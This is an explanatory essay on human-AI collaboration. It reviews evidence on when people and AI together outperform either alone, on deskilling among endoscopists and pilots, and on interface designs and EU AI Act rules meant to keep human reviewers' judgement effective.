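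Kenny Peng, Nikhil Garg and Jon Kleinberg proved a more general version of this in 2025, which they called a no-free-lunch theorem. Amin and colleagues and Campagner and colleagues both rely on it. Except under restrictive conditions, a rule for combining a person's predictions with an AI's can't be counted on to be more accurate than both if it uses only how reliable each side is and not how their judgements are related. This holds even if both sides are well calibrated, meaning that events they call 70% likely happen 70% of the time. Synergy is still possible in a particular hospital, but someone has to find out where each side tends to be right when the other is wrong, or know something about the case at hand.

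The knee and colorectal studies illustrate the difference. In the knee study, the radiologists and the simulated AI were wrong together about 5% of the time, roughly as expected if their mistakes were unrelated. The radiologists would have reached 95% accuracy if they had settled every disagreement correctly and kept every answer on which they and the AI agreed. In the colorectal study, the endoscopists and the AI were wrong together 13% of the time, rather than the roughly 6% expected from unrelated mistakes, perhaps because some clips are hard for anyone. The same approach would therefore have reached at most 87%. The endoscopists still made good use of their limited room for synergy, while the knee study showed no synergy despite having much more room for it.

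These calculations need the right answers, which nobody has at the moment of decision. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) stress in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that synergy is therefore a fact about past cases. It gives a patient some reason to trust the way a clinic works, but the doctor can't use it to decide whether to accept a particular piece of advice. Ferrario and colleagues also note that synergy may not last, since software updates, new kinds of patients and changes in what staff know can alter the pattern of mistakes.

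Synergy is also a relative measure. If a doctor is right 55% of the time, an AI 58% and the two together 60%, they have achieved synergy, but their joint judgement is still a poor basis for treatment. Accuracy may also rise overall but fall for one group of patients, or the gain may take so much of the doctor's time that she sees fewer people. Ferrario and colleagues therefore want researchers to report the size of the gain and the effort it took.

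### What remains for the person as AI improves

The table shows the disagreements between a hypothetical doctor and an AI in 1,000 cases as the AI becomes more accurate. The doctor is right 80% of the time and makes mistakes unrelated to the AI's.

| AI's accuracy | Doctor right, AI wrong | AI right, doctor wrong | Share of disagreements in which the doctor is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 160 | 160 | 50% |
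| 95% | 40 | 190 | 17% |
| 99% | 8 | 198 | 4% |

With the best AI, she could in principle still correct eight of its ten mistakes, but she would have to pick them out of 206 disagreements. If she overrode the AI on all eight and on only nine of the other 198, the pair would be less accurate than the AI alone. A person in this position needs a specific reason to think the case is an exception, not just a general feeling that the AI is wrong.

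A person most dependably improves on an AI's accuracy when she has information that it lacks. The child-welfare workers had heard the caller, and a doctor may notice that a patient is too frightened to describe her symptoms honestly. In Amin and colleagues' model, a person who has even one such cue, and allows properly for the rest, can always improve on the AI. This advantage may not last, because new sensors and fuller records can give the AI information that only the person used to have. She may also be able to type the missing fact into the program and let it revise its answer, though she would still have to notice the fact and realise that it matters.

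A person may also improve accuracy in unusual cases, because an AI with high average accuracy may be unreliable on a kind of case that was rare in its training data. But a person who relies on the AI may not notice when a case is of that kind. Margondai and colleagues cite an experiment in which management consultants with an AI completed 12% more tasks and worked 25% faster on work that suited it. On a task just beyond the AI's abilities, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to be correct than those who didn't.

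It is uncertain how long people will keep their advantage in unfamiliar situations. Margondai and colleagues say people are still better than AI at handling novel problems and judging the limits of their own knowledge. But much of their evidence comes from tests published between 2023 and 2025, and they acknowledge that several gaps narrowed or closed while they were writing. People are also not always good at unusual cases. The fire crews at the oil pumping station had decades of experience, but little of it applied.

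Some decisions have no correct answer against which to score the person or the AI. *Addressing the Synergy Gap* (Turchi, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) contrasts weather forecasting, where everyone knows what a good forecast is, with allocating healthcare, where the people affected may disagree about the goal. An AI can estimate how many lives each plan would save, but somebody still has to decide whether to save the most lives, treat the sickest first or give everyone an equal chance.

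Officials can make some of these choices in advance and build them into the software. For example, the people running a screening programme can decide how many false alarms to accept to find one more cancer. Other choices depend on the individual. Two patients with the same tumour and the same forecast may want different treatments, because one would accept months of illness for a small chance of a cure and the other would not. A more accurate forecast would help both, but the doctor could not choose a treatment from the forecast alone.

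## What happens to skill over time

A doctor can correct an AI's mistakes only while she is skilled enough to recognise them. That skill depends on practice, and working with an AI changes what she practises.

### How people learn to recognise things

Fire commanders learned their cues by judging many different fires and soon finding out whether they were right. A trainee endoscopist, who examines the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube, learns to find polyps in much the same way. She searches the bowel wall, decides whether a pale patch is worth removing, and hears from her supervisor or the pathologist whether she was right.

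Software that draws a box around each suspected polyp can give an endoscopist more examples to learn from by showing her growths she would have overlooked. If she has already searched that stretch of bowel herself, the box also gives her prompt feedback. But if she waits for the box, she practises confirming polyps much more than finding them. Either way, she learns nothing about the polyps that both she and the software miss.

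An experienced endoscopist who stops searching may lose her skill, which is called deskilling. A trainee who has always used the software may never acquire the skill, and comparing her results before and after would not reveal this, because she was never good at it. Someone else may learn from the software and later work better unaided than if she had never used it. To find out which has happened, researchers have to test people without the software. For trainees, they also need a comparison group that trained without it.

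Someone who performs worse without the machine may still have the skill. An endoscopist, for example, may still be able to find polyps but be looking less carefully, which she could correct much faster than she could relearn the skill.

### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which deals mainly with industrial plants. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator has to watch the automatic controls and take over when they can't handle a problem. That happens mostly when the plant has an unusual fault, so the operator needs more skill than the job used to require, but has had less practice.

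Suppose a pilot used to land by hand 200 times a year, and an automatic system now does it for her but fails once in 1,000 landings. She will have to take over about once every five years, probably in bad conditions.

Bainbridge thought both manual skill and knowledge would suffer. A practised operator makes a few smooth adjustments, while one who is out of practice tends to overcorrect. People also recall knowledge more easily when they use it often, and they learn whether a strategy works by trying it and seeing the result. The automated plants of her time relied on operators who had learned by running plants by hand, and she doubted the next generation would have the same skills. She concluded that the most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators would rarely have to step in.

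Her argument matters most where someone has to take over at once, as a pilot must if the automation fails during a landing. A screening clinic can postpone its appointments if its software crashes, but it still needs skilled staff because the software may miss a cancer even when it is running normally.

### What pilots forget

Bainbridge's paper was an argument with few measurements. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested part of that argument in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* by having 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still mostly scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising failed instruments.

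Pilots whose thoughts wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these mental tasks. This suggests that pilots can keep some of their skill by following what the automation does, though pilots with weaker skills may also have found the automation harder to follow. The researchers had no earlier scores for the same pilots, so they couldn't measure how much skill anyone had lost.

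Manual skill may decline. In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 airline pilots fly an approach by hand, using only basic instruments. Long-haul pilots followed the correct path less precisely than short-haul pilots. Long-haul pilots also make far fewer landings, so automation may not be the main cause of the difference. A pilot whose flying has become less precise can still fly safely.

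In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often when conditions allowed. In 2016, auditors at the Department of Transportation found that the FAA could not tell how often airline pilots did so, and had no adequate way to check how well they flew by hand or monitored the automation.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

Much less evidence exists about doctors' skills. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced polyp-detection software in late 2021. The software was on for some dates and off for others, so the same endoscopists still did some colonoscopies without it. Each of the 19 had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years' experience.

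The researchers compared colonoscopies from about three months before the software arrived with those from about three months afterwards. They left out the first 100 at each centre, when staff were still getting used to the software. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) or cancer. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

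| | Colonoscopies | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the software arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, with the software off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with the software on | 734 | 25.3% |

Without the software, detection fell by 6 percentage points overall (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it fell at all four centres. Advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about six per 100 colonoscopies, though the study was too small to rule out a modest change.

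The main difficulty is that the patients also changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022. The centres used the spare capacity to see more people from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients included more men, who have more adenomas, but were also slightly younger. Adjusting for sex and for whether patients were over 60 barely changed the result. But the researchers could adjust only for what the centres had recorded, and in 37% of cases they had not recorded why the patient needed a colonoscopy. Doctors may also have worked faster with so many patients to see, and the study had no data on how long they spent looking.

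*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists seasonal variation as another possible explanation for the fall in detection rates. Chance may also have contributed. The two centres with the highest initial rates had the largest falls, as one would expect if those initial rates were unusually high.

The results with the software on make these explanations more plausible. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which such software raised detection by about 8 percentage points. With the same gain over their old standard, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 36% of patients, but they found them in 25.3%. Something may therefore have lowered detection whether the software was on or off. The doctors may have searched less carefully, since the software can mark only what they bring into view, or the patients may have had fewer adenomas.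 The software may also have been less useful in these clinics than in the trials.

Budzyń and colleagues argue that doctors with this much experience were unlikely to change much in a few months for reasons unrelated to the software. That is reasonable, but their experience also makes it surprising that they would lose a skill so quickly after using software for only about half their colonoscopies. If the software caused the fall, it seems more likely to have changed the doctors' attention than reduced their ability. The researchers suggest that doctors may have become less motivated and less focused, and cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less when they had polyp-detection software.

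A drop in attention would also bias the evidence for the software. In a randomised trial where the same doctors work with and without AI, they may search less carefully when the AI is off, which would make it look more useful than it is.

### Replies and later studies

In a reply, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggested that doctors may move their attention to other parts of the job. With software watching for polyps, an endoscopist might spend more effort on exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding which growths matter. They call this skill reallocation, and think it becomes dangerous when a hospital doesn't preserve the skills that staff need if the software fails. This is plausible, but the Polish study didn't measure whether the doctors had improved at anything else. In their own reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described their work as a way of generating hypotheses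 and called for rigorous trials.

Mori also worked on a Norwegian trial that had a different result. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without software, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

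| | Before | With software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Once it was removed, neither group was reliably better or worse than before, after adjustment for differences between patients.

This doesn't rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval after the software was removed corresponds to a detection rate of roughly 23% to 31%, which includes a fall of about 5 percentage points. They also gained nothing from the software while they had it, and some of the endoscopists in the trial found its sound signal disturbing. If the experienced doctors never relied on it, they would have had little reason to get worse without it.

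The inexperienced doctors' results are harder to interpret because trainees often improve with time, and their last phase came about 17 months after their first, on average. If they would have improved without the software, staying at the same level could mean that the software held them back. The trial had no comparison group of trainees who worked without it throughout, and three of the seven inexperienced doctors did only 14 to 25 colonoscopies each in the last phase.

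The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm may disappear after people stop using the software. A temporary effect would be consistent with a change in attention, but the two studies also differed in their patients, software and measures of detection.

A third study found signs of learning. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed a Japanese centre for three years after it installed software in half its examination rooms. The study compared 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. Endoscopists who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the software arrived improved even in the rooms without it. Those who had started below 25% neither improved nor declined in those rooms.

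The doctors who improved may have learned from the software or from three more years of practice. The study can't separate the two explanations because no group of doctors at the centre worked entirely without AI. *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an editorial on the study, calls the result reassuring but notes that some of the researchers had helped to develop the software. It also wrongly states that the Polish decline was greatest among less experienced endoscopists, when all the Polish doctors were experienced.

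Doctors who find more adenomas with the software may not be finding more of the ones that matter. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, pointed out that the Japanese doctors had found more invasive cancers without the software than with it. They suggest that the boxes draw doctors' attention to trivial growths. The Japanese researchers' *Reply to Henry and East* gives the numbers as 31 without the software and 16 with it. The researchers argue that the cancers, at about 2 centimetres on average, were too large for the software to have caused doctors to overlook them, and that the patients probably differed. A split that uneven between two groups of equal size would happen by chance only about once in 25 times, so the result deserves a proper test. The numbers of high-grade adenomas were much closer, at 79 without the software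 and 72 with it.

### Learning from a machine

The clearest way to test whether people learn from a machine is to train them with it and then take it away. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three endoscopists who had trained with polyp-detection software and three who had trained without it. Each trainee had done at least 500 supervised colonoscopies. The comparison covered the first 1,000 that each of them then did alone and without AI.

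The endoscopists who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for those who had trained without it. They also found sessile lesions, which are flat and easy to miss, in more patients (12.5% against 7.1%). These results are evidence against a warning by Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov, who had written in a letter about the Polish study that trainees with AI might not learn to search properly and might miss lesions that the software does not flag. The AI-trained endoscopists also seemed to take about a minute longer over each examination, perhaps because they had learned from frequent alerts to look closely, though the times were missing for 38% of patients.

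The sample of 6,000 patients makes this study look stronger than it is, because it compares only three doctors with three others. Orzeszko and colleagues cite earlier research in which trainees' detection rates ranged from 14% to 36%. If trainees' rates typically differ from the average by about 6 percentage points, the average rates of two randomly chosen groups of three would differ by 5 points or more over a quarter of the time, even if everyone had trained the same way. The researchers also used existing records rather than assigning doctors to a kind of training.

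In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, and strong programs soon became widely available for training. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used a strong program to grade 5.8 million moves that professionals had played between 1950 and 2021. The professionals' moves improved markedly after such programs appeared. Players also made more moves that nobody had played before, and these tended to be better than earlier new moves had been.

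Players can't consult a program during an official match, so this measures unaided skill. Part of the improvement may come from memorisation, since a professional can learn the openings a program plays most often without understanding why they work. The grading also favours anyone who plays like a program, though this matters less when the program is much stronger than any human. The study compares periods and has no group of professionals who did not use AI, but the timing makes AI a likely cause.

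An experiment in Turkish high schools shows that access to AI can also hinder learning. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes how nearly a thousand students practised mathematics problems with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, a version designed to give hints instead of answers, or only their books and notes. Students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher on the practice problems than those without AI, but 17% lower on the exam that followed, which everyone took without AI. Students with the hint version scored 127% higher in practice and about the same on the exam as those who had practised without AI.

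Many students with the ordinary chatbot asked it for the answer, and a teacher looking at their practice scores would have thought they were learning well. The hint version prevented the harm but didn't improve exam results, so even a large improvement while using a machine may disappear without it. The hints may not explain the whole benefit, because teachers had also given that version correct solutions, while the ordinary chatbot often made mistakes.

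### Attempts and feedback

A Go professional chooses every move in a match herself. Afterwards, she can go back to any position and see how the program rates her move and the alternatives. She practises on many varied positions and gets detailed feedback soon after. The students who asked for answers saw just as many problems, but without trying to solve them. This difference probably explains much of why the professionals learned and the students didn't, though the two groups also differed in skill, motivation and the quality of the AI they used.

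The colonoscopy studies are harder to interpret because nobody recorded whether the doctors searched before they looked for the boxes. Two doctors with the same software could practise quite different skills. The results may differ because the better Japanese endoscopists used the boxes to check their own searches while some of the Polish doctors let the boxes guide them, but this is a guess.

Feedback is useful only if it is correct. A box that software draws around a patch of bowel is a prediction, and it takes a pathology report to confirm what the patch was. A trainee who treats every box as correct may learn to repeat the software's false alarms, and she will get no correction on the lesions it misses. Go programs are unusual because they play so much better than their users that their evaluations are nearly always a good guide.

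People also need feedback to learn when to trust an AI, which is a separate skill from doing the task. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis of synergy. Only ten had any condition that gave people the right answer after each case. A typical experiment had a single session of about 30 cases with no practice, so most participants had little chance to learn where the AI tended to be wrong.

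Synergy was higher with feedback (g = 0.12) than without it (g = −0.17), though each value could be due to chance. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers (g = 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without). An explanation may help people only when they can find out whether it led them to the right answer. However, none of the experiments varied only feedback, so other differences between them may account for the pattern.

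Berger and colleagues also looked at three studies that had published results for each case. People learned to follow a more accurate AI only when the cases contained useful signals about whether they or the AI were likely to be right. Many workplaces provide neither such signals nor feedback. An endoscopist, for example, may not learn of a missed growth until the patient returns years later with cancer.

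## Designs and working procedures that protect judgement

When feedback comes late, a hospital can't rely on experience alone to teach its staff when to trust a machine. But it can choose what the machine does, when its advice appears, which cases go to a person and how staff train. Choices that protect judgement usually take extra time or reduce accuracy somewhat on ordinary cases.

### How much the machine does

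A system has a higher degree of automation if it handles more of the stages from gathering information to acting on it, or does more of the work at any stage. A program that marks converging aircraft on a radar screen has a lower degree than one that also tells the controller which aircraft to turn.

Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues pooled 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014). With more automation, people performed better and had a lighter workload while the system worked, but they had poorer situation awareness and coped worse when it failed. The harm was most likely when the system moved from analysing information to choosing the action.

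A designer might still reasonably choose more automation. Suppose it raises the share of correct decisions by 5 percentage points when the machine works and lowers it by 40 points when the machine fails. If all mistakes are equally serious, more automation is better unless the machine fails in more than one case in nine. If a mistake during a failure does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary one, the limit falls to about one case in 800.

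Experts may separate analysis from action less sharply than these experiments suggest, because a controller who sees the label "conflict" may already be thinking of a turn.

### Flagging a decision or naming the action

A system can also warn someone that a decision is important without recommending anything. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues call this an attention signal and call a recommendation an action signal. They compared the two in chess, where a program can identify the best move very reliably. About 300 players from 55 countries took part, including 36 with master titles. In some games, the AI showed the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it only flagged such moments, and in the rest it gave no help.

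Action signals improved the flagged move the most, but players then made more mistakes and took longer to decide on the moves that followed. Attention signals improved the flagged move less, but players also played better afterwards. Overall, players did better with either kind of signal than without help, so the later mistakes did not cancel out the benefit of the recommended moves. For experts, attention signals gave more than 70% of the benefit of action signals. Weaker players benefited less from them, presumably because knowing that a good move exists doesn't help much if you can't find it.

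Poulidis and colleagues think recommendations made players put in less effort. INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* quotes a player who admitted getting lazy and trusting the recommended moves without calculating. Klein's model suggests a related problem, because a player who receives only a move has to work out afterwards what to expect and what to watch for.

The recommended move may also lead to a position that the player can't handle, because chess programs usually assume perfect play from then on. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) compares their advice with advice that allows for how the person is likely to continue. Suppose one move wins only if the player finds a difficult follow-up, which she would do 40% of the time, while another leads to a simple position that she would win 60% of the time. A program that assumes perfect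 play recommends the first move, though she would win more often with the second. According to the paper's analysis, an adviser who can step in only once should suggest the move with the best expected result given the person's own later play. The tests used simulated players modelled on large numbers of online games. The same reasoning might apply in a hospital, where the treatment that works best in expert hands could be a poor choice for a team that has never practised it.

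Chess is a favourable setting for attention signals because the warnings reliably meant that there was something to find. Most sepsis alerts, by contrast, are false, and staff may pay less attention to a warning that gives no reason. People also need time to work out how to respond to an attention signal. A pilot about to hit another aircraft doesn't have that time and needs an instruction to climb or descend.

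### Judging before seeing the advice

Designers can also make people think for themselves by holding back a full recommendation. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three ways of doing this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Their 199 participants chose ingredient swaps to cut the carbohydrates in meals, with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to choose before they saw the advice, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked.

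People accepted wrong advice less often with these designs than when the advice and an explanation appeared straight away. However, they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. The designs helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than they helped others.

In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with an AI. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. The extra step did not make them slower overall.

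People who judge a case before seeing the AI's advice are more likely to keep their own answer, whether it is right or wrong. This does more harm than good if they already reject too much correct advice, as the doctors did in four of the medical studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed. A hospital should find out which mistake its staff make more often before it adds this step. A forced wait of 30 seconds a case also adds 50 minutes to a day with 100 cases, and some people will spend the wait thinking about something else.

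### Confidence scores and explanations

A confidence score is a program's estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. Suppose a program gets 90 of 100 cases right. It gives high scores to 80 cases and gets 98% of them right, but it gets only 58% of the other 20 right. A doctor who checks just those 20 will see about eight of the program's ten mistakes. If she picked cases at random, she would have to check about 84 to see as many.

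This works only if the program is less confident when it is wrong. The red marks in the second SUV experiment, for example, would not have flagged a mistake the program made with high confidence. A high score on a wrong answer can do more harm than no score, because it gives people a reason not to check.

Explanations are supposed to help people judge whether an AI's answer makes sense in a particular case. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, in *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), tested this with 200 people who classified prices with an AI's advice. Some of them also saw which features had influenced each answer. The explanations made the AI seem more transparent. This perceived transparency was directly linked to accepting less wrong advice, but it also went with greater trust in the AI's competence and a feeling that the AI was responsible for the result, both of which were linked to accepting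 more wrong advice. The researchers found no comparable effects for correct advice.

The study randomly assigned only the explanations. Trust and responsibility were participants' own perceptions, so the study can't establish that these perceptions caused people to accept wrong advice. It does suggest why an explanation can fail even when people read and understand it.

Explanations are more useful when people can check them against something else. If the child-welfare program had shown "no earlier investigations" beside a low score, a worker with the family's file open could have seen the mistake at once. A coloured patch on a scan gives a radiologist less to check, because it shows which area influenced the result but not whether the tissue there is diseased. This may be why passages from the source worked better than written explanations in the experiment with articles about endangered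 animals.

### Dividing the cases

All these designs rely on a person to combine the AI's advice with her own judgement, and she may do it badly, as radiologists did in a 2023 experiment by Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes the researchers' conclusion that, unless radiologists can correct how they weigh the AI's predictions, it is best to give each case to either a radiologist or the AI, and only rarely to a radiologist with AI help.

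The table shows how this could work, using invented numbers for 1,000 scans. The AI's confidence is high on 700 of them and low on the other 300.

| | Correct when AI is sure | Correct when AI is unsure | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reads everything | 693 | 210 | 903 |
| Radiologist reads everything | 658 | 255 | 913 |
| AI reads the 700, radiologist the 300 | 693 | 255 | 948 |

Dividing the scans between the AI and the radiologist gives the best result and cuts her reading by 70%, but nobody looks at the seven scans on which the AI is confident and wrong. MASAI divided the work less drastically, with at least one radiologist reading every mammogram.

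The division also depends on the AI identifying which cases are hard for it. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, warns against assuming that it can. Automated systems often can't detect the limits of their own abilities, and even one that detects high uncertainty may not hand over to a person unless its designers built it to. In 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky, and the crash was fatal.

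A different suggestion appears in an interview with Alex Moehring, another of the radiology researchers, on the website of MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy. Developers could train an AI to focus on information that people tend to overlook, even if this makes the AI less accurate by itself. The AI's evidence would then overlap less with people's own, so they would have less evidence to count twice.

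### Training and feedback on overrides

The simplest training is to tell people that the machine makes mistakes, but such a warning did not help Skitka's students catch events that the aid failed to announce. Letting people experience the mistakes may work better. For *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid fail a few times in training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had not. The experiment was too small to estimate the benefit precisely, and extra checking takes time.

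The AI's mistakes in training also need to resemble its mistakes at work, in both kind and frequency. Trainees who see only absurd errors may not learn to catch plausible ones. If half the advice in training is wrong, they may learn to reject advice from a system that is right 95% of the time at work.

People who override a machine also need to know how their overrides turned out. Suppose a doctor overrides a program 20 times in a month and is right eight times. If her hospital tells her only that she overrides too often, she may stop doing it altogether. The hospital would help her more by telling her that she was right in seven of the eight cases where she had examined the patient, but in one of the 12 where she had seen only the scan. She would then know which kind of override to keep making. To give her this feedback, the hospital has to find out the right answer in each case she overrode.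 If it also wants to know which of the program's errors she missed, it has to check the cases where she accepted the advice.

### An assistant in Nairobi's clinics

Penda Health runs a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer with three years of training and a one-year internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Consult, a tool that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the clinical officers' notes for mistakes.

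In the first version, clinicians had to press a button to get advice, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. The second version runs whenever a clinician finishes an important part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the list of medicines. A green tick means the model has found no problem. A yellow bell means a moderate concern, which the clinician can open or ignore. A red alert interrupts her with a message that she has to acknowledge, though she can then leave her decision unchanged.

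Penda had to adjust when the alerts appeared as well as how often. It had first considered checking the notes when a patient left for the laboratory or the pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and was reluctant to change it. Early versions also gave red alerts for too many gaps in the patient's history. Penda relaxed the threshold for these gaps but kept red alerts for missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse. It added the green tick because clinicians were waiting to see whether a warning would appear.

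From January to April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians at 15 clinics. The study covered almost 40,000 visits, and 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 of them without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The table shows how much less often the physicians found errors in visits with the tool.

| Type of error | First month | Next seven weeks |
|---|---|---|
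| Taking the patient's history | 17% fewer | 32% fewer |
| Ordering tests | 14% fewer | 10% fewer |
| Diagnosis | 6% fewer | 16% fewer |
| Treatment | 4% fewer | 13% fewer |

The first-month results for diagnosis and treatment could be due to chance. That month, clinicians with the tool left a red alert unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about the same share as in the comparison group, where the model ran without showing clinicians its alerts. Penda then began an active rollout, in which respected colleagues coached the clinicians and managers told each of them how often they left alerts unresolved and how they compared with others. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% in the comparison group.

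Korom and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to this rollout. But Penda had also refined the prompts and sped up the tool during the first month, so comparing the two periods can't show how much the coaching contributed. Penda's measure also counted every unresolved alert against the clinician, even if she had good reason to disagree with it.

The physicians' ratings have limits too. By their standards, about 57% of visits without the tool had a treatment error, compared with about 49% with it. When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed on whether it contained an error only somewhat more often than they would have by chance. The physicians also judged the care from the notes alone, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, so some of the improvement could be better record-keeping.

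When the model's final response was a green tick, the physicians still found errors in 21% of diagnoses and 34% of treatment plans. A clinician who reads the tick as approval could make an error of omission.

The median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 minutes without it. Among patients who answered a follow-up call, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. OpenAI funded the study, employed seven of its 18 authors, selected the physician raters and took part in the analysis and reporting.

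A later randomised trial by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, was more independent. The Gates Foundation paid for it. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the trial's design or analysis, though two authors held stock options in Penda. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients and compared 52 clinical officers who had the tool with 51 who did not. Its main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included unresolved symptoms that brought a patient back, unplanned emergency care and harm such as a missed diagnosis.

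Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. In absolute terms, the plausible range was from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it could easily miss a smaller benefit.

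Experts again rated the diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI group's notes more highly. Consultations took a median of 11 minutes in both groups, which suggests that the tool need not add as much time as it did in the earlier study.

For the clinicians using the tool, rejecting good advice was a much larger problem than accepting bad advice. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 918 of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed 195 of the alerts fully, 573 partly and 232 not at all, and the panel considered 716 of these responses unjustified. Even if those 716 included the responses to all 82 remaining alerts and to all 195 fully followed ones, clinicians wrongly disregarded some or all of a sound alert in at least 439 cases.

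Unlike the earlier study, the trial added no incentives to use the tool, which may have reduced the tool's effect. The trial also began four days after that study ended, in the same network and with a new random assignment. Some clinicians in the comparison group had therefore probably just used the tool for weeks, and anything they had learned from it would narrow the gap between the groups.

Two weeks may also be too short to see some benefits. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, credits the tool with helping her notice signs of a heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis. If she had missed it, follow-up calls over 14 days might not have revealed the mistake.

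### What EU law asks of the reviewer

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including some that authorities use in policing, border control, welfare and emergency dispatch. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output, which the Act calls automation bias. Organisations that use these systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

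When a system identifies people remotely, for example from security video, the EU AI Act generally requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border, migration and asylum authorities where it would be disproportionate.

The EU postponed these duties in July 2026, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists, such as welfare and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law regulates.

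Whether a required reviewer catches errors depends on what she can see and do. The child-welfare workers had family records to check faulty scores against, while the passport officers often chose the wrong face from a list. The law would treat both groups' work as human oversight. The EDPS concludes that adding a person is unlikely by itself to prevent harmful decisions, and that reviewers may lack the time, expertise or authority to intervene.

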